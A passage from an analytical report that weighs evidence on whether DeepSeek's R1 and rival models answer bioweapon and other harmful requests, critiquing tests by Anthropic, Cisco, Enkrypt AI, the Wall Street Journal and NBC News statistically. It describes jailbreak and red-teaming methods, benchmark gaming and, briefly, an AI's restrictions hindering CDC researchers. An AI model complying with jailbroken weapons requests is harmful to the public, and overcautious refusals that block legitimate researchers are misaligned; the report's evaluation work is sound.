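| February | "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" | "the DeepSeek model" | None |
| 6 March | Answered "most" weaponization questions | R1 | None |
| 25 June | "rarely refusing" | Both versions of R1 | 4 refusals in 24, for R1-0528 only |
| 10 September | "frequently complied" | Both versions of R1 | The same |

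Taken literally, Amodei's phrase "no blocks whatsoever" means a refusal rate of zero, while "most" could describe any refusal rate below 50 per cent. Four refusals in 24 are consistent with "most" but not with "no blocks whatsoever". However, those refusals came from R1-0528, which did not exist in February, and Anthropic has never published a count for the original R1.

The simplest explanation for the change is that Amodei exaggerated a little in conversation and his colleagues were more careful in writing. DeepSeek may also have trained R1-0528 to refuse more, or Anthropic may have used different questions. The figures don't show which is right. Even if the original R1 had refused none of the same 24 questions, Fisher's test comparing that with R1-0528's 4 refusals would give a p-value of about 0.11, too high to show that the two versions differ.

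Clark's wording also varied within the September document. Clark wrote in one answer that R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions, and in another that it was "freely responding" to harmful questions about producing biological weapons. The difference between refusing one question in six and refusing none may be small for policy. It matters more as evidence about DeepSeek, because four refusals suggest that R1-0528 had some safeguard for this subject, however weak.

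### Why Anthropic keeps its questions secret

Clark argued that tests relevant to national security should stay private "so that they cannot be gamed by AI developers". Once questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model then scores well because it was trained on the answers. Clark gave R1-0528 as an example. Some public tests had suggested that it was close to the best models, but Anthropic's private tests indicated that it wasn't.

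That example is weak evidence because public and private tests may disagree simply by measuring different things. Clark wrote in September that the original R1 was competitive in mathematics but lagged in reasoning and science, so a model could do well on one public test and badly on a private biology test without anyone having cheated. The general worry is still reasonable. Epoch AI found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Models have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise in public test scores comes from familiarity with the questions.

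The argument is slightly different for refusals. A developer could train a model to decline the 24 published questions but still answer similar unpublished ones, which would make the developer look more careful than it was. This is a reason to hide those questions too, besides the danger that they might teach someone something harmful.

There is much less reason to hide everything else. Anthropic could publish a table of 24 numbered rows showing whether each model refused or answered, without the question text. Nobody could train a model on it, and readers could use it to run the paired test.

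Secrecy also means outsiders have to trust Anthropic's claims about a competitor. Outside partners see its full assessments of Claude, but Clark did not mention any outside check of the DeepSeek results. Companies can share a test without publishing it. SecureBio's virology test, for example, circulates among the major AI companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so several of them can run the same questions on a model and compare results.

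Clark preferred that the government do the testing. In September he recommended that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which later ran its own tests on DeepSeek's models, evaluate leading AI systems under confidential protocols. He acknowledged that Anthropic had limited expertise in national security compared with the government, and wrote that the country needed tests "broadly accepted as legitimate". A government laboratory could keep the questions secret and would not be one of the companies being compared.

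## The Cisco and Enkrypt AI tests

Anthropic kept its questions secret and compared R1 only with Claude. Two security companies had published tests with wider comparisons on 31 January 2025, five days before Amodei's interview came out. Cisco took harmful requests from a public collection and put them to R1 and five American models. Enkrypt AI compared R1 with three models. Cisco got R1 to answer every request, while Enkrypt AI got chemical, biological or cybersecurity information from it in 13 per cent of attempts. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the companies asked different questions in different ways. Neither company reported checking whether R1's answers were correct.

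### How Cisco ran its test

The team came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. In its post on the test, Cisco describes four steps:

1. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 written requests for harmful material.
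2. A program searched automatically for jailbreaks that would make each model answer each request.
3. The team ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their replies.
4. Software checked the replies for refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks.

Cisco put the total cost at less than $50. If that covers all six models, it comes to at most 17 cents per request to each model, so an attacker would not need much money to do the same. Cisco calls its validation "entirely algorithmic", so it is unclear how much checking people did.

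Cisco counted a request as a success if the program found a working jailbreak for it, but doesn't say how many attempts the program could make. It describes the program only as an improvement on the team's earlier jailbreaking method. The test used 50 harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks. Dyos described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, which wrongly suggests that R1 fell for 50 well-known tricks.

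Cisco tested the models at temperature 0, which makes a result easier to repeat but doesn't show how often R1 would refuse at the more random settings that people normally use. The setting has nothing to do with safety rules, but Cisco called it "the most conservative setting", and ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* took this to mean that the models would follow their safety rules as strictly as possible.

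Cisco published no results for requests without a jailbreak, so its test can't show whether R1 would have refused any of the 50 in that form. HarmBench can be used with or without jailbreaks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, for example, collects 81 models' responses to the plain requests.

### What counted as an answer

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if, for example, the code it writes doesn't work. This rule is meant to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. Cisco seems to have used a similar standard, since it reports that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request.

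The 100 per cent figure therefore measures how often R1 complied. Dyos wrote that R1 had provided "recipes for chemical concoctions", but Cisco published none of R1's replies and did not claim that any recipe would work.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length of the replies under review could also alter the rate by up to 30 per cent when a simple program judged them by looking for certain phrases. This matters for R1 because its visible reasoning is long. Cisco did not say how its refusal detector worked, where it cut off the replies or whether it counted harmful material in the reasoning.

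### R1, Llama and the other models

Cisco showed the overall results in a chart. ITPro gives the figures for most of the models, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives Claude's. The last column shows 95 per cent Wilson intervals, calculated as for Anthropic's 24 questions.

| Model | Developer | Requests answered | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
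|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 of 50 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16–40% |

ITPro mistakenly gives Claude's rate as 26 per cent, the same as o1-preview's. SecurityWeek reports rates of 36 to 96 per cent for the models between R1 and o1-preview, which supports the higher figure for Claude.

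R1 was far easier to jailbreak than Claude or o1-preview, and luck can't plausibly explain gaps that large. But R1 refused no requests and Llama refused only two. Since R1 differed from each other model only on the requests that model refused, McNemar's paired test gives p-values of 0.5 for the comparison with Llama and about 0.016 for GPT-4o. These results therefore give no good reason to think that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama, although it was probably somewhat easier than GPT-4o.

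In its summary, Cisco contrasted R1 with "other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Llama resisted only two of the 50 requests. An early commenter on the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o hardly did better than R1. GPT-4o, a closed American model, answered 43 of the 50 requests, so the results don't divide neatly between Chinese and American models or between open and closed ones.

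### How many requests concerned weapons

Only a few of the 50 requests can have concerned chemical or biological weapons. HarmBench's seven categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. The second category includes illegal drugs, so even a separate figure for it would not be specific to weapons.

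Mazeika and colleagues also sort the 400 requests by form. There are 200 "standard" requests, which stand on their own, 100 "contextual" ones, which come with background material, and 100 for copyrighted text. Later studies make it possible to work out how many belong to the chemical and biological category. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), a study of language models in science, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 3.57 per cent of the contextual requests in this category, with a standard deviation of 18.90 per cent. If a model answers exactly one request out of *n*, then

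rate = 1/*n*  and  standard deviation = 1/√*n*

Both figures give *n* = 28. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, has a clue about the standard requests. It reports that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, answered 3.6 per cent of the chemical and biological requests, which fits either one of 28 standard requests or two of 56 standard and contextual requests together. Either way, HarmBench very probably has 56 requests in this category.

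A random sample of 50 from the full set should then contain about

50 × 56/400 = 7

The number could easily range from 3 to 11 by chance. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), another team's jailbreak study, drew a different random sample of 50 from HarmBench, and the number was 8.

Cisco's sample may have held slightly more chemical and biological prompts. Its summary mentions six categories rather than seven, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* includes chemical and biological prompts among them. Copyright may be the missing category. HarmBench normally counts a copyright request as successful only if the reply contains the protected text, so R1 would be unlikely to succeed on all of the dozen or so copyright requests in a sample from the full set. If Cisco drew its 50 prompts from the other 300, the sample would contain about nine on chemical and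 biological subjects on average.

### The results by category

Cisco published its results by category only in an image of a table, part of which ITPro described. R1's rate was 100 per cent in every category, while Claude's was 87.5 per cent for cybercrime and averaged 26.24 per cent across the others. These figures fit a sample of 50 requests in which Claude answered seven of eight cybercrime requests and 11 of the other 42 (26.19 per cent). If there were only eight cybercrime requests, one different reply would have changed Claude's rate in that category by 12.5 percentage points.

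A reader who had looked at the table wrote on an internet forum that R1, Llama and GPT-4o did equally badly on chemical and biological safety. R1 answered everything, so the claim implies that the other two refused nothing in that category. The overall results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Llama resisted only two requests out of 50 and GPT-4o seven. If seven of the 50 requests were chemical or biological and each model's refusals fell at random, there would be a 74 per cent chance that Llama refused none of those seven and a 32 per cent chance that GPT-4o refused none.

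If the reader is right, Cisco found no difference between R1 and two of the best-known American models on chemical and biological requests, which is almost the opposite of what the headlines suggested.

Even a larger difference would have been hard to detect. If R1 answered all seven such requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true answer rate runs from about 65 to 100 per cent. Another model would have to refuse at least five of the seven for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level under Fisher's test, or at least six under McNemar's test.

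Guessing the missing figures from the overall rates is risky, because models refuse harmful requests on some subjects much more often than on others. In *SciTrust 2.0*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 3.57 per cent of the contextual chemical and biological requests but 40.74 per cent of those on cybercrime. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported that a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, much smaller than R1, answered about 48 per cent of HarmBench's standard requests, roughly twice the rate of two versions of GPT-4. In the chemical and biological category, however, all the DeepSeek models blocked the jailbreaks, and the GPT models were more vulnerable. That study used different models and attacks, so it doesn't contradict Cisco's result for R1, but it does show that a model can be worse than another overall and still better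 at blocking requests about weapons.

### Whether cheap training weakened the safeguards

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, "chain-of-thought self-evaluation" (in which R1 checks its own reasoning) and distillation.

To test this, Cisco would have needed to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with these methods and one without, but it reported no such comparison. The six models it tested differ in data, size, developer and safety training, any of which could explain the gaps.

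Some of Cisco's results count against the suggestion. The reasoning model o1-preview did best, and Llama 3.1, which isn't a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause, because making the small distilled models can't have changed R1. It could matter only if Cisco had tested one of those models, and a reader asked under the post how many parameters the tested model had.

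Another reader proposed a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety controls. This would fit the lack of safety tests in DeepSeek's January paper. If it is right, DeepSeek could make a similar model safer without giving up its training methods.

ITPro said that no direct evidence linked the training to the result. Other writers were less careful. The Internet Governance Project's *The Frontier Illusion* (2025), a blog post from a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that the findings "strongly suggest" that haste and cost-cutting had compromised R1's safety. The technology news site Techzine reported that the researchers believed R1's training had undermined the safeguards of V3, its base model. Cisco's post contains no results for V3.

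*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compared R1 with V3, using HarmBench requests from every category except copyright and an automatic classifier, Llama-Guard, to judge the replies. It found R1 "significantly less safe" than V3 in some categories, including chemical and biological weapons. This is better evidence for Cisco's suggestion than Cisco's own test, but it doesn't show which part of the training made the difference. Learning to reason may have weakened V3's refusals, or DeepSeek may have given R1 fewer examples of requests to refuse. The comparison also doesn't show whether low cost was a factor, since a more expensive version of the same training might have had the same effect.

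### What outsiders could check

Cisco published enough to explain its general approach but too little for anyone to repeat the test exactly. It did not publish:

- the 50 requests it drew
- the jailbreaking program, or the number of attempts it made
- the models' replies
- the rule for deciding whether a reply was a refusal
- whether it ran R1 itself or used a hosted service.

Working jailbreaks and harmful replies are best kept private, but HarmBench is already public, so Cisco could have identified the 50 requests by number. Readers could then have counted the weapons requests instead of estimating how many there were. Several commenters on the post asked for examples or a detailed procedure.

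*DeepSeek Says "Xi Jinping is a Dictator"* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) describes a blogger's attempt to check Cisco's result. In a conversation in Korean, he gradually led R1 towards criticism of the Chinese government. He concluded that Cisco's test was valid and that R1 was more vulnerable than other AI platforms, but he asked only about politics, wrote his own prompts by hand and reported no results from any other model. His experiment shows that a persistent user could get round some of R1's political restrictions, but it has no bearing on weapons.

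### Enkrypt AI's 13 per cent

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers five kinds of test: bias, harmful content, toxic language, insecure code and CBRN. The company's best-known figure, that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output, comes from the harmful-content test, which covered subjects such as criminal planning, guns and drugs. The gap between the two models was much smaller in the CBRN test.

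Despite its name, the CBRN test used "malicious queries related to Chemistry, Biology, and Cybersecurity", with no mention of radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), a later article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the same result but spells out CBRN as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anyone who read only the article would think the test had covered nuclear weapons.

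R1 produced CBRN information in 13 per cent of the attacks. Enkrypt AI gave the other models' results only as ratios, from which their approximate rates follow:

| Model | Reported result | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | R1 is 2 times as vulnerable | about 6.5% |
| o1 | R1 is 3.5 times as vulnerable | about 3.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | R1 is 3.5 times as vulnerable | about 3.7% |

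The ratios sound more dramatic than the gaps of about 6 to 9 percentage points. Enkrypt AI also gave no separate rates for chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. In its insecure-code test, 78 per cent of the attacks on R1 succeeded, so hacking questions may account for much of the 13 per cent.

The company also did not say how many queries it used, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. With 54 queries, seven successes against R1 and two against o1 would produce the reported rate and ratio, but Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.16, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 108 queries, the same percentages would mean 14 successes against R1 and four against o1, and the p-value would fall to about 0.02.

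All three rivals were closed models. Without Llama or another open model for comparison, the test can't show whether R1 was unusual among models that anyone could download. Cisco's results suggest it may not have been.

The contrast with Cisco's 100 per cent is probably due mainly to Cisco's automated search for jailbreaks. Enkrypt AI describes jailbreak techniques for its harmful-content test, but for the CBRN test it says only that it entered malicious queries. Although it calls these queries attacks, they sound like plain requests.

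If these were plain requests, R1 failed to give the information 87 per cent of the time, which seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's "no blocks whatsoever" a few days later. But some of those failures may not have been refusals. Enkrypt AI says the test checks for "graduate level" content, so a willing but shallow answer might have counted as a failed attack. The 13 per cent success rate could reflect R1's limited knowledge as well as its safeguards, and Enkrypt AI published no refusal rate that would separate the two.

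The company nevertheless rated R1's CBRN risk "HIGH". It gave the same rating for toxic language, where 6.68 per cent of attacks succeeded, and for bias, where 83 per cent succeeded. The rating evidently doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, and the report gives no threshold for it.

### The mustard gas answer

Enkrypt AI illustrated the CBRN test with one exchange, in which R1 gave a detailed answer to a question about how mustard gas, a chemical weapon used in the First World War, reacts with DNA. The company called this "a clear biosecurity threat" in its press release *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025).

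News outlets repeated the example more widely than the 13 per cent figure. Davies (2025) opened the Euronews article *'Harmful and toxic output'* with it, and Computer Weekly also reported it in *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*.

The published answer explains how a mustard agent damages DNA inside a cell. It doesn't cover how to make, obtain, store or release the chemical, which an attacker would need to know. The mechanism is standard material in toxicology, and also in pharmacology because doctors have used related compounds against cancer since the 1940s. A medical student could reasonably ask the same question. The subject matter doesn't go beyond an advanced textbook, though R1 explained it quickly and clearly.

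Mazeika and colleagues removed questions like this from HarmBench. They found that tests of harmful requests often included questions that students and researchers have good reasons to ask, and that developers probably wouldn't want their models to refuse. Enkrypt AI treated R1's answer as a failure, but a refusal might have been worse. The company didn't publish the other models' replies to the question, so it isn't clear whether they refused to answer.

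Enkrypt AI presented the answer it published as a threat in itself, but that answer is harmless and can't support a claim that others were dangerous. Some of the unpublished answers may have been more worrying, since a careful company wouldn't print the most dangerous one it had obtained.

Enkrypt AI doesn't mention having a chemist or other expert check this answer or any other. A checklist of risks on the web page for its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) marks "Confabulation", the tendency of models to make things up, as "Not Tested". A fluent answer with serious mistakes could therefore have counted towards the 13 per cent, even though it might hinder a real attacker.

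### What the testers sell

Both companies sell protection against the problems they reported. Cisco says in its post that its method resembles the one in AI Defense, its security product, and stresses that "third-party guardrails" are important for businesses. Enkrypt AI describes itself as an AI security and compliance platform. In its report, it recommends automated red-teaming, content filters and continuous monitoring, and gives its contact details at the end.

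This gives both companies a reason to publish alarming results quickly, while R1 was in the news. That incentive may also affect smaller decisions, such as which example to print or whether to lead with "11x" rather than "13 per cent". It doesn't make the results false. Security companies have the staff and tools for this kind of work, and Cisco worked with university researchers. Inventing results would also be risky because other people could download R1 and run HarmBench on it.

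A company that sells guardrails benefits if customers worry about every model, so its commercial interest also gives it no particular reason to target DeepSeek. Cisco's results embarrassed Meta and OpenAI as well, and it has since criticised American models more directly. In a later report on closed models, Cisco found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro 73.35 per cent of the time, compared with 18.10 per cent for single-message attacks. Its researchers also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

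## The Wall Street Journal's test and later press tests

The Wall Street Journal tested DeepSeek in early February 2025 and, unlike Cisco and Enkrypt AI, had no security product to sell. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted its article on 10 February. *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (Schechner, 2025) opened with three examples: instructions to modify bird flu, a manifesto defending Hitler, and a social-media campaign promoting self-harm among teenagers. Based on tests by the Journal and by AI safety experts, Schechner wrote that such material was easier to get from the DeepSeek app than from its leading American competitors.

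### Who obtained what

Schechner's opening doesn't separate the Journal's results from the experts', but two summaries of his article do for most of the examples. *DeepSeek R1 is more vulnerable to manipulation than other AI models* (2025), from the Ukrainian technology news site Mezha, lists what the Journal's reporters themselves got from R1. Tech Monitor lists what three security companies got.

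| Who tested R1 | What they obtained |
|---|---|
| The Journal's reporters | Instructions for a bioweapon attack, a pro-Hitler manifesto, a phishing email with malicious code, the self-harm campaign |
| Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail |
| CalypsoAI | Advice on evading the police |
| Kela | Malware |

The table omits the bird flu instructions because neither summary mentions them and Schechner credits them to the experts and the Journal jointly. They probably came from the Journal, because its reporters obtained the instructions for a bioweapon attack and none of the security companies' examples in the table concerns biology. The bird flu instructions and the bioweapon instructions may be the same reply.

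Some of the experts' findings were already public. On 29 January, Meyer (2025) reported in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* that researchers could trick DeepSeek's AI into giving bomb-making instructions. Two days later, Axios (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* that Unit 42 had used basic jailbreaks to get R1 to help with phishing emails.

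Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, told the Journal that DeepSeek was more vulnerable to jailbreaking than other models. According to Tech Monitor, he said that his team had achieved jailbreaks "at a much faster rate" and had noted an absence of "minimum guardrails". He gave no figures there, and "faster" could mean fewer attempts or less time. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports "significant bypass rates" with little or no expertise needed, but its examples come from one of the smaller distilled models, so they are poor evidence about the app. Rubin may have had other tests in mind when he spoke to the Journal.

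### Direct requests and jailbreaks

The Journal found some guardrails. When a reporter asked DeepSeek to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, it rejected the premise as false and harmful. It also directed people who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines. Schechner includes DeepSeek among the developers whose apps refuse direct requests for instructions on making weapons of mass destruction. The reporters needed jailbreaks to get the harmful replies.

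Mint's headline gives the wrong impression by describing DeepSeek as "offering" bioweapon information. The Wall Street Journal used a better verb, "coaxed", in the title of its podcast episode about the test, *Dangerous Content Can Be Coaxed From DeepSeek* (2025).

The refusals are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, a few days earlier, that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Perhaps the Journal tested the app, where DeepSeek may have been running a filter, while Anthropic tested the model without one. Or the questions may have differed, since R1 could have been trained to refuse a blunt request for a weapon of mass destruction but not a technical question about one step in making it. Amodei may also have exaggerated.

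Testing the app let the Journal compare two consumer products as people use them, a clear advantage over Cisco's test. Cisco didn't say how it had accessed R1, so its results may describe a system that few members of the public ever used. However, the Journal's results are weaker evidence about R1's weights.

ChatGPT refused the same prompts. Tech Monitor says that "other Western AI models" also refused them, but Mezha mentions only ChatGPT. Schechner says the testing showed R1 was more susceptible to jailbreaks than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though the comparison with Gemini and Claude may have come from the experts.

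The Journal could not reach DeepSeek for a response. Schechner noted that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024 that included a pledge to test their models.

### What a few prompts can show

The Journal showed that R1 could fail in this way, and one example is enough to show that. It also showed that reporters could cause the failure, though this may not have taken much skill, since Tech Monitor describes the jailbreaks as simple.

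Mezha and Tech Monitor don't say how many prompts the reporters tried or how many times they tried each one, so their reports don't show how often R1 would comply with such requests. If R1 gave the bioweapon instructions at the first attempt, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its compliance rate would run from about 21 to 100 per cent. If the reporters needed ten attempts, the interval would run from about 2 to 40 per cent.

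The comparison with ChatGPT is weak too. R1 complied with four requests that ChatGPT refused, only one of them about biology. Even if the reporters tried only those four, McNemar's paired test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so the difference could be due to chance. With six such pairs, the p-value would have been about 0.03.

A bigger problem is how the reporters arrived at their prompts. A reporter who wants to know whether a chatbot can be made to give harmful answers will naturally try jailbreaks until one works. If she then gives the same prompt to a rival chatbot, the comparison favours the rival, because she picked the prompt for its effect on the first. Suppose two chatbots are equally weak, and each jailbreak has a 20 per cent chance of working on either one, independently of the other. The rival will refuse each prompt that worked on the first 80 per cent of the time, and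 will refuse four in a row about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A reporter could easily conclude that the first chatbot was much less safe.

The Journal may not have worked like this, and the 41 per cent is too high if jailbreaks that work on one chatbot tend to work on others. But giving two models identical prompts is fair only if the tester chose the prompts without looking at either model's replies. Otherwise, the tester should search for the best jailbreak for each model separately, with equal effort. Cisco's program searched separately for each model, and it succeeded far more often with GPT-4o than with o1-preview, both OpenAI models. A refusal by ChatGPT therefore means little unless we know which model was answering.

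Tech Monitor calls the tests "controlled experiments", which is too generous. It mentions no biologist or other expert who checked whether the bioweapon instructions were correct. Like Cisco's 100 per cent figure, the Journal's result is evidence only that the model complied. A reporter without training in biology could not reliably tell whether the instructions were accurate or just plausible inventions.

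### NBC News's test of OpenAI's models

Eight months later, NBC News ran a larger test on OpenAI's models and published some of the counts. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-5 mini* page dates the investigation to 10 October 2025. According to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), the reporters used a single jailbreak, which they did not publish, to get hundreds of replies with instructions on subjects including explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

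| Model | Where people could use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reached a message limit | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | 0 of 20 |

The two open models were tested enough times to give a fairly precise rate, with a 95 per cent interval of about 94 to 99 per cent. GPT-5's 20 refusals are less conclusive, because its true failure rate could still be up to about 16 per cent. NBC didn't say how many attempts the percentages for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were based on, or how many of the requests in each row concerned biological or chemical weapons.

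The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini show why a tester needs to name the model. At the time, ChatGPT could switch free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. A user could therefore start with GPT-5, which had refused all of NBC's harmful questions, and be moved in the same window to GPT-5-mini, which had answered about half of them.

NBC also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about bioweapons from gpt-oss-120b. Accounts of the Journal's test don't mention a similar expert review. Individual steps often seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. Ten answers from one model are a small sample. But the jailbreak worked on gpt-oss-120b almost every time, as it did on one other model, so a model can comply with nearly every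 request and still give instructions that probably wouldn't work.

OpenAI told NBC that asking for help with mass harm breaks its rules and that it constantly refines its models to address such risks. It had said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. Journalists can evidently find jailbreaks that a company's own tests miss.

NBC then tried its jailbreak on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, asking about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all four declined. ChatGPT, which had been the safer model in the Journal's comparison, was now on the less safe side. NBC's result shows that one jailbreak worked on several OpenAI models but not on four others. It doesn't show that ChatGPT was less safe than all its main American rivals, although many people drew that kind of conclusion about R1 from the Journal's article. Meta's Llama 3.1 had done almost as badly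 as R1 in Cisco's test, so a different attack might well have succeeded against the newer version that NBC tried.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons

In July 2026 the Journal reported that hundreds of real users had asked ChatGPT for information on making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

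The Next Web adds that experts in biology and terrorism examined some of the conversations and judged the information dangerously accurate. Their judgment is more alarming than Batalis's, but they were looking at different models and perhaps at the worst conversations. Neither summary reports how many of the hundreds of users got a useful answer, or how many were curious, writing fiction or doing legitimate research. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry that seems to summarise the same report, omits the word "some" and so makes it sound as if chatbots routinely provide such instructions.

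The Journal also reported that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees were still finding problematic replies. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, since that would block health researchers. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions did hinder researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

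Scientists had raised similar concerns in April 2026, when the New York Times reported on transcripts they had shared. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint, says that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before release, and that the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations shared by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each gave information that could help someone cause biological harm. These testers could judge the replies far better than a reporter. They also knew which questions to ask, so their results may overstate what a beginner would get. The companies replied that their safeguards were improving and that the chatbots did not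 provide enough information to cause real-world harm, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

### DeepSeek and its American rivals

These reports make the contrast the Journal drew in February 2025 look less sharp. The Next Web reports that by 2024 OpenAI's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could persuade ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. So when ChatGPT refused the Journal's prompts, OpenAI had reason to believe that a more patient user would get further. R1 was probably still easier to jailbreak than most of its rivals, as Cisco had found, but the difference was in how much effort a user needed. Jailbreak success rates also ranged from 8 to 88 per cent across the 15 American models in a later Cisco test.

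NBC's figures for the gpt-oss models matter most for judging R1, because they are American models with open weights. The jailbreak worked on them almost every time, which again suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of how well it resists such attacks. But NBC didn't report trying the same jailbreak on R1, so its results don't show which model is more vulnerable. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested DeepSeek and nine other chatbots on the same scenarios, but these covered violence such as school shootings and stabbings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* begins with DeepSeek wishing a tester "happy (and safe) shooting" after a conversation about rifles. Like the bird flu example, this doesn't show how often DeepSeek would say such a thing.

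The later reports also concern newer models, most of them far more capable than those of early 2025. A guide from a 2025 or 2026 version of ChatGPT may be more dangerous than anything R1 could have written, even if R1 was more likely to write one. But OpenAI was able to find and suspend the users who asked for such guides because they were using its service. DeepSeek could do the same with users of its app, but it cannot see what people ask when they run R1 on their own machines.

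## Later tests of DeepSeek models

Academic researchers, DeepSeek itself and the US government all later tested R1 or later DeepSeek models. Most published one overall figure for many kinds of harm, which, like Cisco's 100 per cent, doesn't show how the model treated requests about weapons. A few gave separate results for chemistry or biology, and these are the best check on what Amodei and the others had said.

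### R1's results by category

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* has the clearest breakdown. The team put 200 plain HarmBench requests to R1 and three other models, and used Llama-Guard to mark each reply as harmful or harmless. It reported percentages, which convert exactly into whole numbers of harmful replies:

| Category | Requests | R1 | V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 1 (3.6%) | 2 (7.1%) |
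| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 | 5 |
| Illegal activities | 58 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) | 27 (13.5%) |

The fourth model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, gave only one harmful reply, to a chemical or biological request.

R1 gave 24 more harmful replies than V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, and half of that difference came from the 28 chemical and biological requests. V3 gave a harmful reply to only one of those 28. For this category, McNemar's paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 if R1 also gave a harmful reply to that request, and about 0.002 if it did not. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the gap, even with so few requests.

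This is good evidence that the original R1 often answered such requests without any trickery. But Llama-Guard flagged only 13 of the 28 replies as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with "no blocks whatsoever". Some of those 13 may also have had nothing to do with weapons, since HarmBench puts illegal drugs in the same category. The team's example of a dangerous request in this category concerns a toxic pesticide. Llama-Guard also did not check whether the chemistry in the replies was correct.

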